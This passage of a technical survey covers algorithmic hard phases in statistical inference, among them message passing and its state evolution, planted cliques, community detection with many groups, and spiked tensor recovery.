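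State evolution and the potential φ are two descriptions of the same function. A short calculation, which Li (2026), in *Almost Sharp Equivalence between Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials*, gives in a different notation, shows that

φ′(m) = (m − F(m)) / (2Δ).

The fixed points of AMP, where F(m) = m, are therefore exactly the stationary points of φ. The overlap increases where φ slopes downwards, because F(m) is larger than m there, and decreases where φ slopes upwards, so AMP always moves downhill on φ. A better input estimate never gives a worse output, which means that F(m) never decreases as m increases. The overlap therefore cannot jump over a fixed point, and if it starts below one, it stays below it.

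For Gaussian entries, F(m) = m/(m + Δ). At Δ = 1/2, an overlap of 0.01 nearly doubles at each of the first few steps. It reaches 0.12 after four steps and 0.48 after ten, and converges to 0.5, the minimum of φ found earlier. At Δ = 2, the overlap roughly halves at every step.

If the entries of x* have mean zero, m = 0 is always a fixed point, so AMP needs a nonzero initial overlap. A random guess has an overlap of about 1/√N. If each step multiplies the overlap by a constant factor, it takes a number of steps proportional to log N to reach constant size. Montanari and Wein (2022), in *Equivalence of Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials in Rank-One Matrix Estimation*, note that AMP can also start from the leading eigenvector of Y.

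On sparse graphs, the recursion is harder to solve because it tracks a whole distribution of messages, but the logic is otherwise the same. Ricci-Tersenghi, Semerjian and Zdeborová (2018), in *Typology of phase transitions in Bayesian inference problems*, ran BP on large random instances and found that its behaviour matched the predictions well.

### Two minima and the hard phase

When φ has a single minimum, AMP reaches it and is optimal. AMP can be suboptimal when φ has two minima, one at a small overlap (often zero) and one at a large overlap. The global minimum gives the accuracy of the best possible estimate, but AMP starts with almost no overlap and stops at the first minimum it reaches.

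As the noise decreases, a problem of this kind usually passes through three phases:

- **Impossible.** The global minimum is at m = 0, and no method does better than guessing. A second minimum may already exist at a large overlap, but it is higher.
- **Hard.** The minimum at large overlap is now the lower one, so a solver with unlimited time can recover much of x*. AMP remains at the uninformative minimum.
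- **Easy.** The uninformative minimum has disappeared, and AMP goes all the way to the global one.

The information-theoretic threshold separates the impossible phase from the hard phase, and the algorithmic threshold separates the hard phase from the easy phase. Physicists call the algorithmic threshold a spinodal, the point where a metastable state ceases to exist. The optimal overlap jumps at the information-theoretic threshold, as in a first-order phase transition such as freezing. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point even though ice has lower free energy, and AMP in the hard phase similarly stays in a metastable state even though another state has lower free energy.

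Running AMP for longer does not help, and neither does restarting it from another random guess. The function φ has a maximum between the two minima. AMP returns to the uninformative minimum if its initial overlap is below this maximum, and reaches the good minimum if it starts above. Someone who already knew enough about x* could therefore use AMP to find the rest, but a random guess has an overlap of only about 1/√N, which is far too small in a large system.

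Some problems have no hard phase. For the spiked matrix with random signs, φ has only one minimum over m ≥ 0 at each noise level Δ. This minimum moves away from zero continuously once Δ drops below 1, so AMP is optimal for every Δ.

### A matrix with 8% nonzero entries

Suppose now that each entry of x* is +1 or −1 with probability ρ/2 each, and 0 otherwise. The posterior mean of an entry given a reading r is

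g(r) = ρ e^(−m/2Δ) sinh(r/Δ) / (1 − ρ + ρ e^(−m/2Δ) cosh(r/Δ)).

When m and r are small, this is close to ρr/Δ. The reading contains m x*, and x*² averages ρ, so

F(m) ≈ (ρ²/Δ) m.

A small overlap therefore shrinks if Δ is above ρ² and grows if Δ is below it. This is also the noise level below which the leading eigenvector of Y starts to carry information about x*. (With nonzero entries of ±1/√ρ, as in the previous section, that level was Δ = 1.)

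Antenucci and colleagues worked out the rest of the potential for ρ = 0.08. As Δ decreases, the minimum at large overlap appears at Δ ≈ 1.041ρ². Since φ(0) = 0, it becomes the global minimum when its value of φ drops below zero, at the information-theoretic threshold Δ ≈ 1.0295ρ². The hard phase continues after m = 0 loses stability at Δ = ρ². Just below that point, the uninformative minimum moves to a small positive overlap, and it disappears only at Δ ≈ 0.9805ρ².

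| Noise, Δ/ρ² | Minima of φ | Best possible overlap | Overlap reached by AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.041 | only m = 0 | zero | zero |
| 1.0295 to 1.041 | m = 0, and a higher one at large m | zero | zero |
| 1 to 1.0295 | m = 0, and a lower one at large m | large | zero |
| 0.9805 to 1 | one at small m, and a lower one at large m | large | small |
| below 0.9805 | only the one at large m | large | large (optimal) |

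Reducing the noise variance by about 5% from its value at the information-theoretic threshold is enough to leave the hard phase. Within that phase, the optimal estimator has a large overlap with the planted solution, while message passing has a small or zero overlap.

### When some accuracy is easy and the best is hard

Between 0.9805ρ² and ρ² in this example, AMP does better than guessing but much worse than the optimum. Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues call such a range a hybrid-hard phase. Their argument applies to any problem where zero overlap is always a fixed point. Near zero, the update has the form

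F(m) ≈ (1 + ε) m + v m²,

where ε is negative below the Kesten–Stigum threshold and positive above it. Besides m = 0, this has a fixed point at m = −ε/v, which makes sense only if it is positive. If v is positive, the extra fixed point exists below the threshold and is unstable. It separates zero from a distant minimum, so the transition is a jump and there is a hard phase. If v is negative, the extra fixed point exists above the threshold and is stable, so the overlap reached by AMP grows smoothly from zero.

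Even when message passing begins to beat guessing smoothly, φ may have a second, lower minimum at large overlaps, so a smooth start is not evidence that message passing is optimal. Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues found hybrid-hard phases in a broad class of sparse problems with two-valued variables, where each constraint treats the two values symmetrically. One example is colouring points red or blue so that no constrained group is all one colour. Within this class, a hard phase never occurs without a hybrid-hard one next to it. Earlier studies of these problems missed this, perhaps because the hybrid range is often thin, as Gamarnik and colleagues remark.

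Adding measurements can also take a problem from an easy phase into a hybrid-hard one and then into another easy phase. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, studied the recovery of a signal from the absolute values of random linear measurements. For a signal with Gaussian entries, AMP learns nothing with fewer than 0.5 measurements per unknown. From 0.5 to 1, it recovers part of the signal, and no method does better. Above 1, the measurements determine the whole signal, but AMP recovers it only above about 1.128.

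### Learning binary weights

A perceptron is an artificial neuron that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. In the planted version, the teacher draws N weights, each +1 or −1, and labels random inputs with the resulting perceptron. The student sees the inputs and labels and has to find the weights.

The N weights contain N bits of information and each label gives at most one bit, so the student needs at least one example per weight. The true threshold is about 1.249 examples per weight, because a student who has partly learned the weights can partly predict the next label, so that label gives less than one bit. Physicists had calculated this value with the replica method, and Barbier and colleagues proved the formula that gives it. At the threshold, the best achievable error on new inputs drops abruptly to zero.

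A version of AMP for this problem reaches zero error only above about 1.493 examples per weight. With 10,000 weights, about 12,490 examples are enough to determine the weights, while AMP needs about 14,930. Between these numbers, AMP still predicts new labels better than chance, but not perfectly. An earlier replica calculation had already given 1.493 as the point where one solution of the equations disappears, but the value's algorithmic meaning became clear only with state evolution.

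The hard phase depends on the weights being discrete. When Barbier and colleagues drew each weight from a mixture of zeros and Gaussian numbers, the optimal error fell smoothly as the number of examples grew. AMP matched the optimal error throughout, and standard logistic regression came very close to it.

Changing the output rule can widen the gap. Suppose the label depends only on whether the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeds some cutoff, chosen to make both labels equally common. Flipping the sign of every weight leaves every label the same, so a student cannot start by matching individual weights to the labels. The threshold is exactly 1 example per weight. Labels remain unpredictable up to that point, so each one carries a full bit of information. AMP does no better than guessing up to 1.36 examples per weight and learns the rule perfectly only from about 1.566. Barbier and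 colleagues also trained a neural network with two hidden layers on these data. It learned the rule only approximately, even with considerably more examples than AMP needed.

### Designing the measurements to remove the hard phase

Supercooled water freezes quickly once it contains a small ice crystal, because the crystal grows at its surface. This process, called nucleation, has no counterpart in an ordinary dense inference problem, where every variable interacts equally with all the others and there is no surface from which a solved region could spread. An engineer can create such a surface through spatial coupling, if they can choose which variables each measurement combines.

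Compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse signal from few linear measurements, is an example. If 10% of the signal's entries are nonzero Gaussian numbers and there is no noise, slightly more than 0.1 measurements per unknown are enough in principle. AMP with ordinary random measurements needs noticeably more. An engineer can couple the problem by arranging the unknowns in a long row of blocks and letting each measurement mix only entries from nearby blocks. The first block gets enough extra measurements to put it in the easy phase.

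AMP then solves the first block. Some measurements combine that block with the second, and subtracting the known entries makes them more informative about the unknown ones. This removes the barrier between the two minima for the second block, so AMP solves it next. The solution spreads along the row like a freezing front as long as the informative state has the lower free energy, which holds down to the information-theoretic threshold. If the row is long enough, the extra measurements are a negligible fraction of the total.

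Shrinivas Kudekar, Thomas Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke used this mechanism in 2011 to explain why certain error-correcting codes perform well, and Krzakala and others applied it to compressed sensing in 2012. The previous section's proof of the spiked-matrix formula, which uses a comparison with a chain of coupled copies, relies on the same effect. But spatial coupling replaces the original problem with a different one, which is not always possible. For example, someone looking for communities in an existing social network cannot choose which pairs of people carry information about each other.

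### Is AMP the best fast algorithm?

Many researchers conjecture that, when the data are fixed, no polynomial-time algorithm is more accurate than AMP in the hard phase. Barbier and colleagues tended towards this view for their models. The conjecture is false in general, because other methods beat AMP on spiked tensors and Gaussian elimination solves noiseless planted XORSAT. Gamarnik and colleagues suggest narrower versions, for instance that AMP is the best among polynomial-time algorithms that tolerate noise, or among those that run in time proportional to the size of the data.

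Even the narrower versions remain unproven, because no known technique can rule out all polynomial-time algorithms. Theorists instead prove that AMP is at least as good as every algorithm in some restricted class. Michael Celentano, Andrea Montanari and Yuchen Wu did so for first-order methods, which alternate between multiplying vectors by the data matrix and applying simple functions to the results. This class includes many forms of gradient descent. With a fixed number of steps, none of these methods has a smaller error than AMP with the posterior mean as its function g. The result rules out improving AMP by tuning it, but it covers only algorithms that closely resemble AMP.

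Montanari and Wein compared AMP with a much broader class of estimators, polynomials in the entries of Y. Each polynomial is a sum of products of entries, and each product corresponds to a small graph. For example, Y₁₂Y₂₃ corresponds to a path from vertex 1 to vertex 3. They proved that, for a polynomial of fixed degree, only the products whose graphs are trees matter as the matrix grows. AMP can evaluate sums over trees efficiently, building them up one level per step. So no polynomial of fixed degree has a smaller limiting error than AMP, and fixed-degree polynomials can come arbitrarily close to AMP's error.

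A fixed degree is a serious restriction, because even computing a leading eigenvector from a random start takes about log N multiplications by the matrix, and so a degree of about log N. Li, who developed most of the formal arguments with the AI model GPT-6, extended the lower bound to degrees that grow more slowly than N^(1/60), a limit that eventually exceeds any constant multiple of log N. The result is strictly asymptotic. For entries that are 0 or 1, even the sharper form of Li's bound has an error term that, for polynomials of degree one, falls below 1 only when N exceeds about 5 × 10³⁰. Li did not try to optimise the exponents.

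Li's theorem also requires the entries of x* to have a nonzero mean. It covers the earlier example of a signal with 2% ones and 98% zeros, but not the matrix with entries 0, +1 and −1. Montanari and Wein's theorem holds when the mean is zero, but it is of little use there, because polynomials of fixed degree and AMP with a fixed number of steps from an uninformative start both do no better than guessing at every noise level, even where the leading eigenvector is informative.

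## How wide is the gap for cliques and communities in graphs?

In the matrix with 8% nonzero entries, reducing the noise by about 5% was enough to cross the whole hard phase. The gap for planted cliques is much wider. In a graph with n vertices, a clique of about 2 log₂ n vertices is large enough to be determined, but every known polynomial-time algorithm needs a clique whose size is proportional to √n, so the ratio between the two sizes grows without limit as n increases. For communities, the width depends mainly on the number of groups, and there is no gap with two groups.

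### Counting neighbours

The quickest way to look for a clique is to pick the vertices with the most neighbours. A vertex of the random graph has about n/2 neighbours, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Planting gives each clique member about k/2 extra neighbours, because it would otherwise be joined to only about half of the other members. This gain is κ = k/√n standard deviations.

The highest degree among n outsiders is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the outsiders' average. The lowest degree among k clique members is about √(2 ln k) standard deviations below the clique's average. Degrees therefore separate the two groups completely only when κ exceeds the sum of these two numbers, which requires k of order √(n log n), as Kučera observed. For n = 10⁶, the clique needs roughly 9,000 vertices.

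### The second eigenvector

Vertex degrees don't capture the connections among clique members. To use these connections, let Xᵢⱼ be +1 if vertices i and j share an edge and −1 otherwise. In the null model, X is a matrix of random signs, and its eigenvalues lie between about −2√n and 2√n. Planting the clique sets a k × k block to ones, which adds a signal with eigenvalue k. As in the spiked matrix model, the leading eigenvector starts to point towards the clique when k exceeds √n.

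Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov turned this idea into an algorithm in 1998. They used the adjacency matrix of zeros and ones. Its first eigenvector mostly reflects the overall density of edges, so the clique shows up in the second eigenvector. The algorithm selects the k vertices with the largest entries there in absolute value, then returns every vertex adjacent to at least three quarters of them. A vertex outside the clique is adjacent to only about half of it, so the second step corrects mistakes from the first.

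Their proof requires k ≥ 10√n and gives a running time of order n³. At n = 10⁶ the clique must have at least 10,000 vertices, which is no better than counting neighbours. But the constant 10 comes from the proof. The largest eigenvalue of X already shows that a clique is present when k is slightly above √n, which is 1,000 vertices for this n.

### Message passing

Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari lowered the constant further in 2015 with a message passing algorithm. Each vertex has a score, and in every round vertex i receives a new score proportional to Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ f(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the old score of vertex j and f is a function to be chosen. Rescale the scores so that those of outsiders have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that clique members score μ higher on average. A clique member then collects a consistent contribution from the k other members and random contributions from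 everyone else. The new difference is

μ′ = κ × E f(μ + w) / √(E f(w)²),

where w is a standard Gaussian. This is the state evolution of the previous section, adapted to a signal that occupies a vanishing fraction of the vertices.

With f(s) = s, the formula gives μ′ = κμ, which grows only if κ > 1. This choice amounts to computing the leading eigenvector, and it has the same threshold. The best choice is f(s) = e^(μs − μ²/2), which is how much likelier the score s is for a member than for an outsider. Then

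μ′ = κ e^(μ²/2).

The difference μ stops growing if it reaches a value satisfying κ² = μ² e^(−μ²). The right side is never larger than 1/e, so if κ > 1/√e ≈ 0.607, no such value exists and the scores separate completely. Counting neighbours gives the starting value, μ = κ. At κ = 0.65, μ climbs slowly past 1, reaches 2.5 in the tenth round and about 15 in the eleventh. At κ = 0.6, μ stalls at 0.9, and outsiders still far outnumber members at every high score because fewer than one vertex in √n belongs to the clique.

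The algorithm takes time of order n² log n, not much more than the time needed to read the graph. In a graph with a million vertices, the algorithm needs a clique of about 607 vertices.

### Counting larger patterns

Deshpande and Montanari asked whether √(n/e) has a fundamental computational meaning. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, found algorithms that work for smaller cliques. Their algorithms take a family of small connected graphs, called patterns, multiply the entries Xᵢⱼ over the edges of each copy of each pattern, and add up the products. For example, a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3 contributes X₁₂X₂₃X₁₃. In the null model, each product is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If all the vertices of a copy lie inside the clique, the product is always +1.

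Suppose that the family contains M labelled patterns on v vertices, including all relabellings of each one. There are about n^v M/v! distinct copies in the graph, and about k^v M/v! of them lie in the clique. Comparing the clique's contribution with the standard deviation of the rest gives

(signal/noise)² ≈ (M/v!) × κ^(2v).

If M grows like c^v v!, this is (cκ²)^v, which grows with v whenever κ > 1/√c. An algorithm that uses a richer family of patterns can therefore find smaller cliques.

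There are v^(v−2) labelled trees on v vertices, so c = e for trees. This gives the same threshold as message passing, because message passing also evaluates sums over trees. Kunisky and Mao add patterns of treewidth 2, which contain cycles but can still be assembled piece by piece, almost like trees. For these patterns c ≈ 9.073, so the threshold falls to 0.332√n.

Checking every placement of a v-vertex pattern would take about n^v steps, which is not polynomial because v has to grow with n. Kunisky and Mao colour the vertices of the graph at random with v colours and count only the copies whose vertices all have different colours. A program can build these counts from smaller pieces, storing only which colours it has used and where the pieces join. Repeating this with new colourings gives a good estimate of the full count. For patterns of treewidth 2, the main step is a matrix multiplication,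 so the running time is about n^2.37 with the multiplication method they assume. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of work by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists a result that lowers the matrix multiplication exponent to at most 9/4, which would reduce the running time to about n^2.25. If the exponent is 2, as many computer scientists believe, this algorithm is about as fast as message passing and can find cliques little more than half the size that message passing requires.

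These constants apply to very large graphs. Kunisky and Mao's theorem covers patterns with up to ln n/(5 ln ln n) vertices, which is about one vertex for n = 10⁶. The figure of 332 vertices for a million-vertex graph is therefore an extrapolation from the asymptotic formula, not a prediction of how a program would perform.

The calculation also shows that sufficiently rich families of patterns would reveal cliques far smaller than √n. The difficulty is that no one knows how to compute the sums in polynomial time. An extreme case is counting the cliques with slightly more than 2 log₂ n vertices.

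### Trading time for a smaller clique

Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov also described a way to improve any of these algorithms. Their method picks s vertices, called seeds, and keeps only their common neighbours. If all the seeds belong to the clique, the rest of the clique remains, along with only about n/2^s other vertices. The remaining graph then has the same kind of planted clique with κ multiplied by 2^(s/2), so an algorithm that failed on the whole graph may succeed on the smaller one.

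The solver does not know which vertices are in the clique, so it has to try many seed sets. A random set of s vertices lies in the clique with probability about κ^s n^(−s/2), so around n^(s/2) attempts are needed. Each extra seed lowers the smallest detectable κ by a factor of √2 and multiplies the running time by √n, so detecting a clique half as large takes n times as long. Kunisky and Mao reduce the running time by processing all the seed sets together in one large matrix multiplication. For cliques of size 0.107√n, message passing with separate seed sets takes n^4.5 steps, while their version takes about n^3.72.

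| Method | Clique size needed | For n = 10⁶ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting neighbours | order √(n log n) | about 9,000 | n² |
| Second eigenvector, as proved in 1998 | 10√n | 10,000 | n³ |
| Message passing | 0.607√n | 607 | n² log n |
| Patterns of treewidth 2 | 0.332√n | 332 | n^2.37 |
| Tree patterns with seeds | 0.107√n | 107 | n^3.72 |
| Exhaustive search | 2 log₂ n | 40 | n^(O(log n)) |

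A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore find a planted clique of size c√n for any fixed constant c > 0. This method does not find a clique of size n^0.49 in polynomial time, because the number of seeds must then grow with log n, which raises the running time to n^(O(log n)).

That is also the running time of a search that works at any detectable size. It goes through all sets of about 2 log₂ n vertices, keeps those that are cliques, and adds the vertices adjacent to every member. At n = 10⁶ there are about 10¹⁹² sets of 40 vertices. A search that only extends sets that are already cliques still meets about 10⁴⁷ of them. (The figure of 40 is itself a leading-order estimate. The exact expected number of cliques in the null graph drops below one at 34 vertices.)

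A running time of n^(O(log n)) is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ, so planted clique, though hard, is easier than searching the random energy table one entry at a time. Semidefinite programming, a pruning algorithm and a variant of Metropolis search also find cliques of order √n, but no known polynomial-time method goes below that order. The constants in front of √n keep falling, so they probably have no deep meaning, but the power of n has not changed since 1998.

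### Communities and branching trees

Belief propagation on the two-group block model starts to amplify small signals at the Kesten–Stigum threshold, dθ² = 1. Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum found this threshold in 1966, before the block model existed, while studying branching processes, in which each individual has a random number of offspring. It matters for networks because the surroundings of a vertex in a sparse random graph look like a family tree, with d children per vertex on average.

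For positive θ, each child in the tree copies its parent's label with probability θ and otherwise draws one of the q labels at random. (For negative θ, a child shares its parent's label less often than it would by chance.) The reconstruction problem is to guess the root's label from the labels t generations below.

The simplest guess of the root's label uses only how often each label appears in generation t. That generation has about d^t descendants, and each agrees with the root more often than chance by an amount proportional to θ^t. The total excess is of order (dθ)^t, while random fluctuations are at least of order d^(t/2), so the ratio of excess to fluctuations is at most about (dθ²)^(t/2). As t grows, this ratio tends to zero below the Kesten–Stigum threshold and to a positive constant above it, where it doesn't keep growing because related descendants share the copying errors of their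 common ancestors.

Counting ignores where the labels sit in the tree, which can matter a great deal. Suppose there are so many labels that two independent draws almost never match. If the same label then appears in two branches that meet only at the root, it almost certainly came from the root. The descendants that inherited the root's label through an unbroken chain of copies form a branching process with an average of dθ offspring each, which can survive forever only if dθ > 1. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) proves that, under some conditions on depth and noise, dθ = 1 is the exact threshold when the number of labels grows. With d = 16, the threshold for reconstruction is then θ = 1/16, compared with θ = 1/4 for counting.

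Belief propagation takes these positions into account, but the distant labels in a network are unknown. It therefore has to start from messages with almost no information in them, which is much like starting from very noisy versions of the distant labels. For any fixed number of labels q, the threshold for reconstruction from very noisy labels is dθ² = 1.

### A spectral method that reaches the threshold

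The leading eigenvectors of the ordinary adjacency matrix work poorly on sparse graphs. A vertex of unusually high degree produces a large eigenvalue with an eigenvector concentrated around that vertex, because walks can go back and forth repeatedly between it and its neighbours. The non-backtracking matrix avoids this by excluding walks that return immediately along the edge they have just used. Its rows and columns represent directed edges, and it has a 1 where the edge u→v can continue as v→w with w different from u.

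The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is about d and reflects only the mean degree. Most of the others lie within a circle of radius √d in the complex plane. The communities produce q − 1 eigenvalues near dθ, which lie outside this circle when d|θ| > √d, or equivalently dθ² > 1. For two groups with a = 5 and b = 1, d is 3 and θ is 2/3, so the community eigenvalue is near 2, while the radius is about 1.73.

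Ghandali (2026), in *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, describes the linearised belief propagation update as θ times the non-backtracking matrix, apart from a correction that removes the uninformative eigenvector with eigenvalue d. Multiplying θ by the community eigenvalue dθ gives the growth factor dθ² found earlier. Several research teams proved that methods based on non-backtracking walks recover two communities above the threshold, and Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that recovery there is possible in polynomial time for any fixed number of communities.

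### How many groups does it take to create a gap?

For two groups there is no gap, because below the threshold no algorithm, however slow, does better than guessing. With five or more groups, exhaustive search can succeed at some signal strengths below the threshold, where no polynomial-time method is known (recounted in Chin, Mossel and colleagues, 2025, *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*). In Ghandali's simulations of five groups in this range, on networks of up to 300,000 vertices, the true groups were a stable fixed point of belief propagation, but every algorithm that started without information about them did no better than chance.

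The change happens around four groups because of the second-order term in the update, which the previous section wrote as F(m) ≈ (1 + ε)m + vm². A positive v produces a jump and therefore a hard phase, and in the recursion on trees, v is proportional to q − 4. Sly (2011), in *Reconstruction for the Potts model*, proved that the Kesten–Stigum threshold is exact for three labels on regular trees of large degree, and that reconstruction remains possible below it for five or more.

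*Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (Mossel, Sly and Sohn, 2022) shows that if distant labels on a tree give no information about the root, then no algorithm can recover the groups in the corresponding graph. The proof compares the neighbourhoods of about n^(1/5) vertices with independent trees and shows that an algorithm would fail even if it were given the labels around the edge of each neighbourhood. The converse does not follow automatically, because an algorithm for the real problem is not given those labels.

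They used this result to prove that there is no gap for three or four groups if the mean degree is above some constant. Physicists also expect no gap for three groups at smaller mean degrees, but a negative v does not prove this, because a second solution could still exist at a large overlap.

With four groups, v vanishes and smaller terms decide whether there is a gap. When edges are more common between groups than within them, Mossel and colleagues proved that reconstruction on the tree is possible below the Kesten–Stigum threshold if the mean degree is less than about 22.27. This settled part of a disagreement between Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues, who had predicted that the gap closes at exactly this value, and Abbe and Sandon, who had conjectured a gap at every degree. When edges are more common within groups, physicists expect no gap for four groups at any degree.

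In October 2026 OpenAI released a result on these cases, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* as "Exact three- and four-state reconstruction thresholds and four-state tree capacity". If the result places the threshold at dθ² = 1 for a tree with the random branching of a sparse graph, then the theorem of Mossel and colleagues implies that the corresponding network has no gap.

### Planted colouring

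Planted colouring has a = 0, so θ = −1/(q−1) and the Kesten–Stigum threshold is a mean degree of (q−1)². For three colours this is 4, which is also the conjectured condensation threshold, so there is no gap.

With five colours, the planted colouring is a stable fixed point of belief propagation above an average degree of about 12.84, so an algorithm that starts close enough will find it. Ghandali's simulations reproduced this value to within one percent. Between 12.84 and about 13.23, the planting is still quiet, so no algorithm can recover the colours from the graph alone. The cavity method places the condensation threshold at 13.23, above which exhaustive search recovers part of the colouring. Belief propagation from an uninformed start succeeds only above 16. The hard phase thus runs from 13.23 to 16, and belief propagation needs about 21% more edges than the information-theoretic minimum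 to succeed from such a start.

More colours widen the gap, because the Kesten–Stigum threshold, (q−1)², grows much faster than the condensation threshold, which is close to 2q ln q. For ten colours, the large-q formula given earlier gives a condensation threshold of about 42, while the Kesten–Stigum threshold is 81. For a hundred colours, the two values are about 915 and 9,801.

### More groups than √n

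In 2011, Aurelien Decelle, Florent Krzakala, Cristopher Moore and Lenka Zdeborová conjectured that polynomial-time recovery stops at the Kesten–Stigum threshold when the number of groups is fixed. Chin and colleagues let the number grow as q = n^χ, with χ between 0 and 1. For χ below 1/2, they found the same threshold. Their algorithm succeeds above it, and low-degree polynomials, a broad class of methods that includes most of the algorithms described so far, fail below it. For χ above 1/2, a polynomial-time algorithm based on non-backtracking walks succeeds below the threshold.

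A signal-to-noise estimate shows why √n is the dividing line. Take two vertices and count the non-backtracking walks of length t between them. There are about d^t/n by chance, with fluctuations of order √(d^t/n). If the vertices belong to the same group, there are about q(dθ)^t/n more. The ratio of signal to noise is

(q/√n) × (dθ²)^(t/2).

When q is much smaller than √n, the first factor is tiny. A single pair then provides almost no evidence unless dθ² is above 1 and longer walks can make up for it. When q is larger than √n, the first factor is large, so the signal can survive even though it shrinks with t. The walks only have to be long enough for two members of the same group to be connected by at least one of them, which requires (dθ)^t ≥ n/q. Substituting that length gives the condition

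dθ^(1/χ) > 1, or equivalently θ > d^(−χ).

Chin and colleagues proposed this as the new threshold and proved that their algorithm works when dθ^(1/χ) exceeds a constant times (log d)². If a million people are split into about 31,600 groups of 32, so that χ = 0.75, and each person has 100 contacts, the Kesten–Stigum threshold requires about ten of those contacts to be in the person's own group. The new condition requires about three, ignoring constants.

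In this regime, detecting that groups exist is much easier than finding them. A sparse random graph has about d³/6 triangles, and planting q groups multiplies this number by 1 + (q−1)θ³. If θ is a positive constant and q grows, the extra triangles eventually become unmistakable, even when q is small enough compared with √n that recovering the groups still appears hard.

Alexandra Carpentier, Christophe Giraud and Nicolas Verzelen then covered most of the remaining cases. In *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities* (2025), they proved that low-degree polynomials fail below the new threshold at any edge density. Their follow-up, *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)* (2025), gives algorithms that match this threshold up to logarithmic factors for the densities that earlier work had left open.

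In these denser graphs, the algorithms count patterns that are more tightly connected than walks, because counting walks is not enough. One construction starts with a cycle, replaces each of its vertices with a small set of vertices, and joins every vertex in one set to every vertex in the next. It then attaches the two vertices being compared at evenly spaced points around the cycle. The graph contains noticeably more copies of this pattern when the two vertices belong to the same group. Carpentier and colleagues note that these algorithms seem unrelated to spectral methods.

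These results are consistent with the original conjecture for a fixed number of groups, but they show that the point where belief propagation starts to amplify small signals is not a general limit on polynomial-time algorithms. With more than √n groups, that point is still at dθ² = 1, but methods faster than exhaustive search succeed below it by comparing pairs of vertices. The low-degree calculation gave the right threshold both below and above √n groups, while the Kesten–Stigum condition gave it only below √n.

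## What does more computing time buy for tensors and noisy equations?

Comparing pairs of vertices helps when a network has very many communities, and tracking pairs of variables helps even more with the spiked tensor. Message passing on the spiked tensor needs a signal stronger by a power of n than a simple pair-tracking method does. Methods that track larger groups can find even weaker signals, but they take longer. Noisy XOR equations have almost the same tradeoff between running time and signal strength.

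### Three signal strengths

For the spiked tensor T = λ v^(⊗p) + W, with p = 3 and noise entries of variance 1, exhaustive search scores each candidate unit vector u by the sum of Tᵢⱼₗuᵢuⱼuₗ over all i, j and l. The planted v scores λ, give or take about 1. A candidate with almost no overlap with v has a standard Gaussian score. If the entries of v are ±1/√n, there are 2ⁿ candidates, and the largest of 2ⁿ such scores is at most about √(2n ln 2), or 1.18√n. Exhaustive search therefore works once λ exceeds some constant times √n. Wein, El Alaoui and Moore (2019), in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA*, recall that for many priors on v this threshold has a sharp constant, below which no test does even slightly better than guessing.

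A faster approach is power iteration, which replaces u by the vector with entries Σⱼₗ Tᵢⱼₗuⱼuₗ and rescales it to length 1. If u has overlap τ with v, the new vector is λτ²v plus noise of length about √n. As long as the signal part is the smaller one, the new overlap is about

λτ²/√n,

which is larger than τ only if τ > √n/λ. A random starting vector has an overlap of about 1/√n, so λ has to be of order n. AMP from a random start fails below the same scale, as do gradient descent and Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise). For general p, the scale is n^((p−1)/2).

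For a matrix, each step multiplies a small overlap by a constant, but for a tensor, the τ² in this formula means that each step shrinks a small enough overlap, whatever the value of λ/√n. Zero overlap therefore remains a stable fixed point when λ is any constant multiple of √n, so AMP's hard phase does not end on that scale.

When λ is much larger than √n, a single step makes a guess with any constant overlap almost perfect. A polynomial-time algorithm for tensors in this range therefore ends with an overlap near 0 or near 1, and the only question is how large λ must be for it to reach a constant overlap in the first place.

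### Flattening the tensor

Emile Richard and Andrea Montanari, who introduced the model in 2014, also proposed a simple starting method called tensor unfolding. It arranges the tensor's n³ entries in a matrix M with n rows and n² columns, one column for each pair (j, l). The signal becomes λ times the outer product of v and the vector of products vⱼvₗ, and the algorithm estimates v by the leading eigenvector of MMᵀ.

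The method can recover the signal for λ well below n, even though the noise part of M has singular values close to n, because those singular values are all nearly equal. The noise therefore contributes to MMᵀ a matrix close to n² times the identity, which shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount and does not change the eigenvectors. Only the deviations from this multiple of the identity can hide the signal. Each entry deviates by about n, so the largest eigenvalue of the deviations is of order n × √n = n^(3/2). The signal contributes λ², which exceeds this when λ is larger than about n^(3/4). Richard and Montanari's proof for p = 3 required λ of order n, which is no better than power iteration, but they conjectured that the method does better.

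Samuel Hopkins, Jonathan Shi and David Steurer proved this in 2015. They also proved that the same scale holds for sum-of-squares algorithms, a hierarchy of increasingly large semidefinite programs. For general p, the scale is n^(p/4).

| Method | Signal needed | p = 3, n = 10⁴ | p = 4, n = 10⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | n^(1/2) | 100 | 100 |
| Unfolding, sum-of-squares | n^(p/4) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
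| Power iteration or AMP, random start | n^((p−1)/2) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The numbers omit constant factors. Unfolding is a short, practical algorithm that succeeds over a wide range of signal strengths where AMP recovers no information about the signal. So AMP is not the best polynomial-time algorithm for every noisy planted problem.

Unfolding can also be run as an iteration that keeps one number for each index and one for each pair of indices, and alternately updates each set from the other. AMP stores only the n numbers for single indices. When AMP starts at random, the products uⱼuₗ of its numbers contain almost no information about vⱼvₗ, whereas unfolding estimates the products vⱼvₗ directly.

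### The Kikuchi hierarchy

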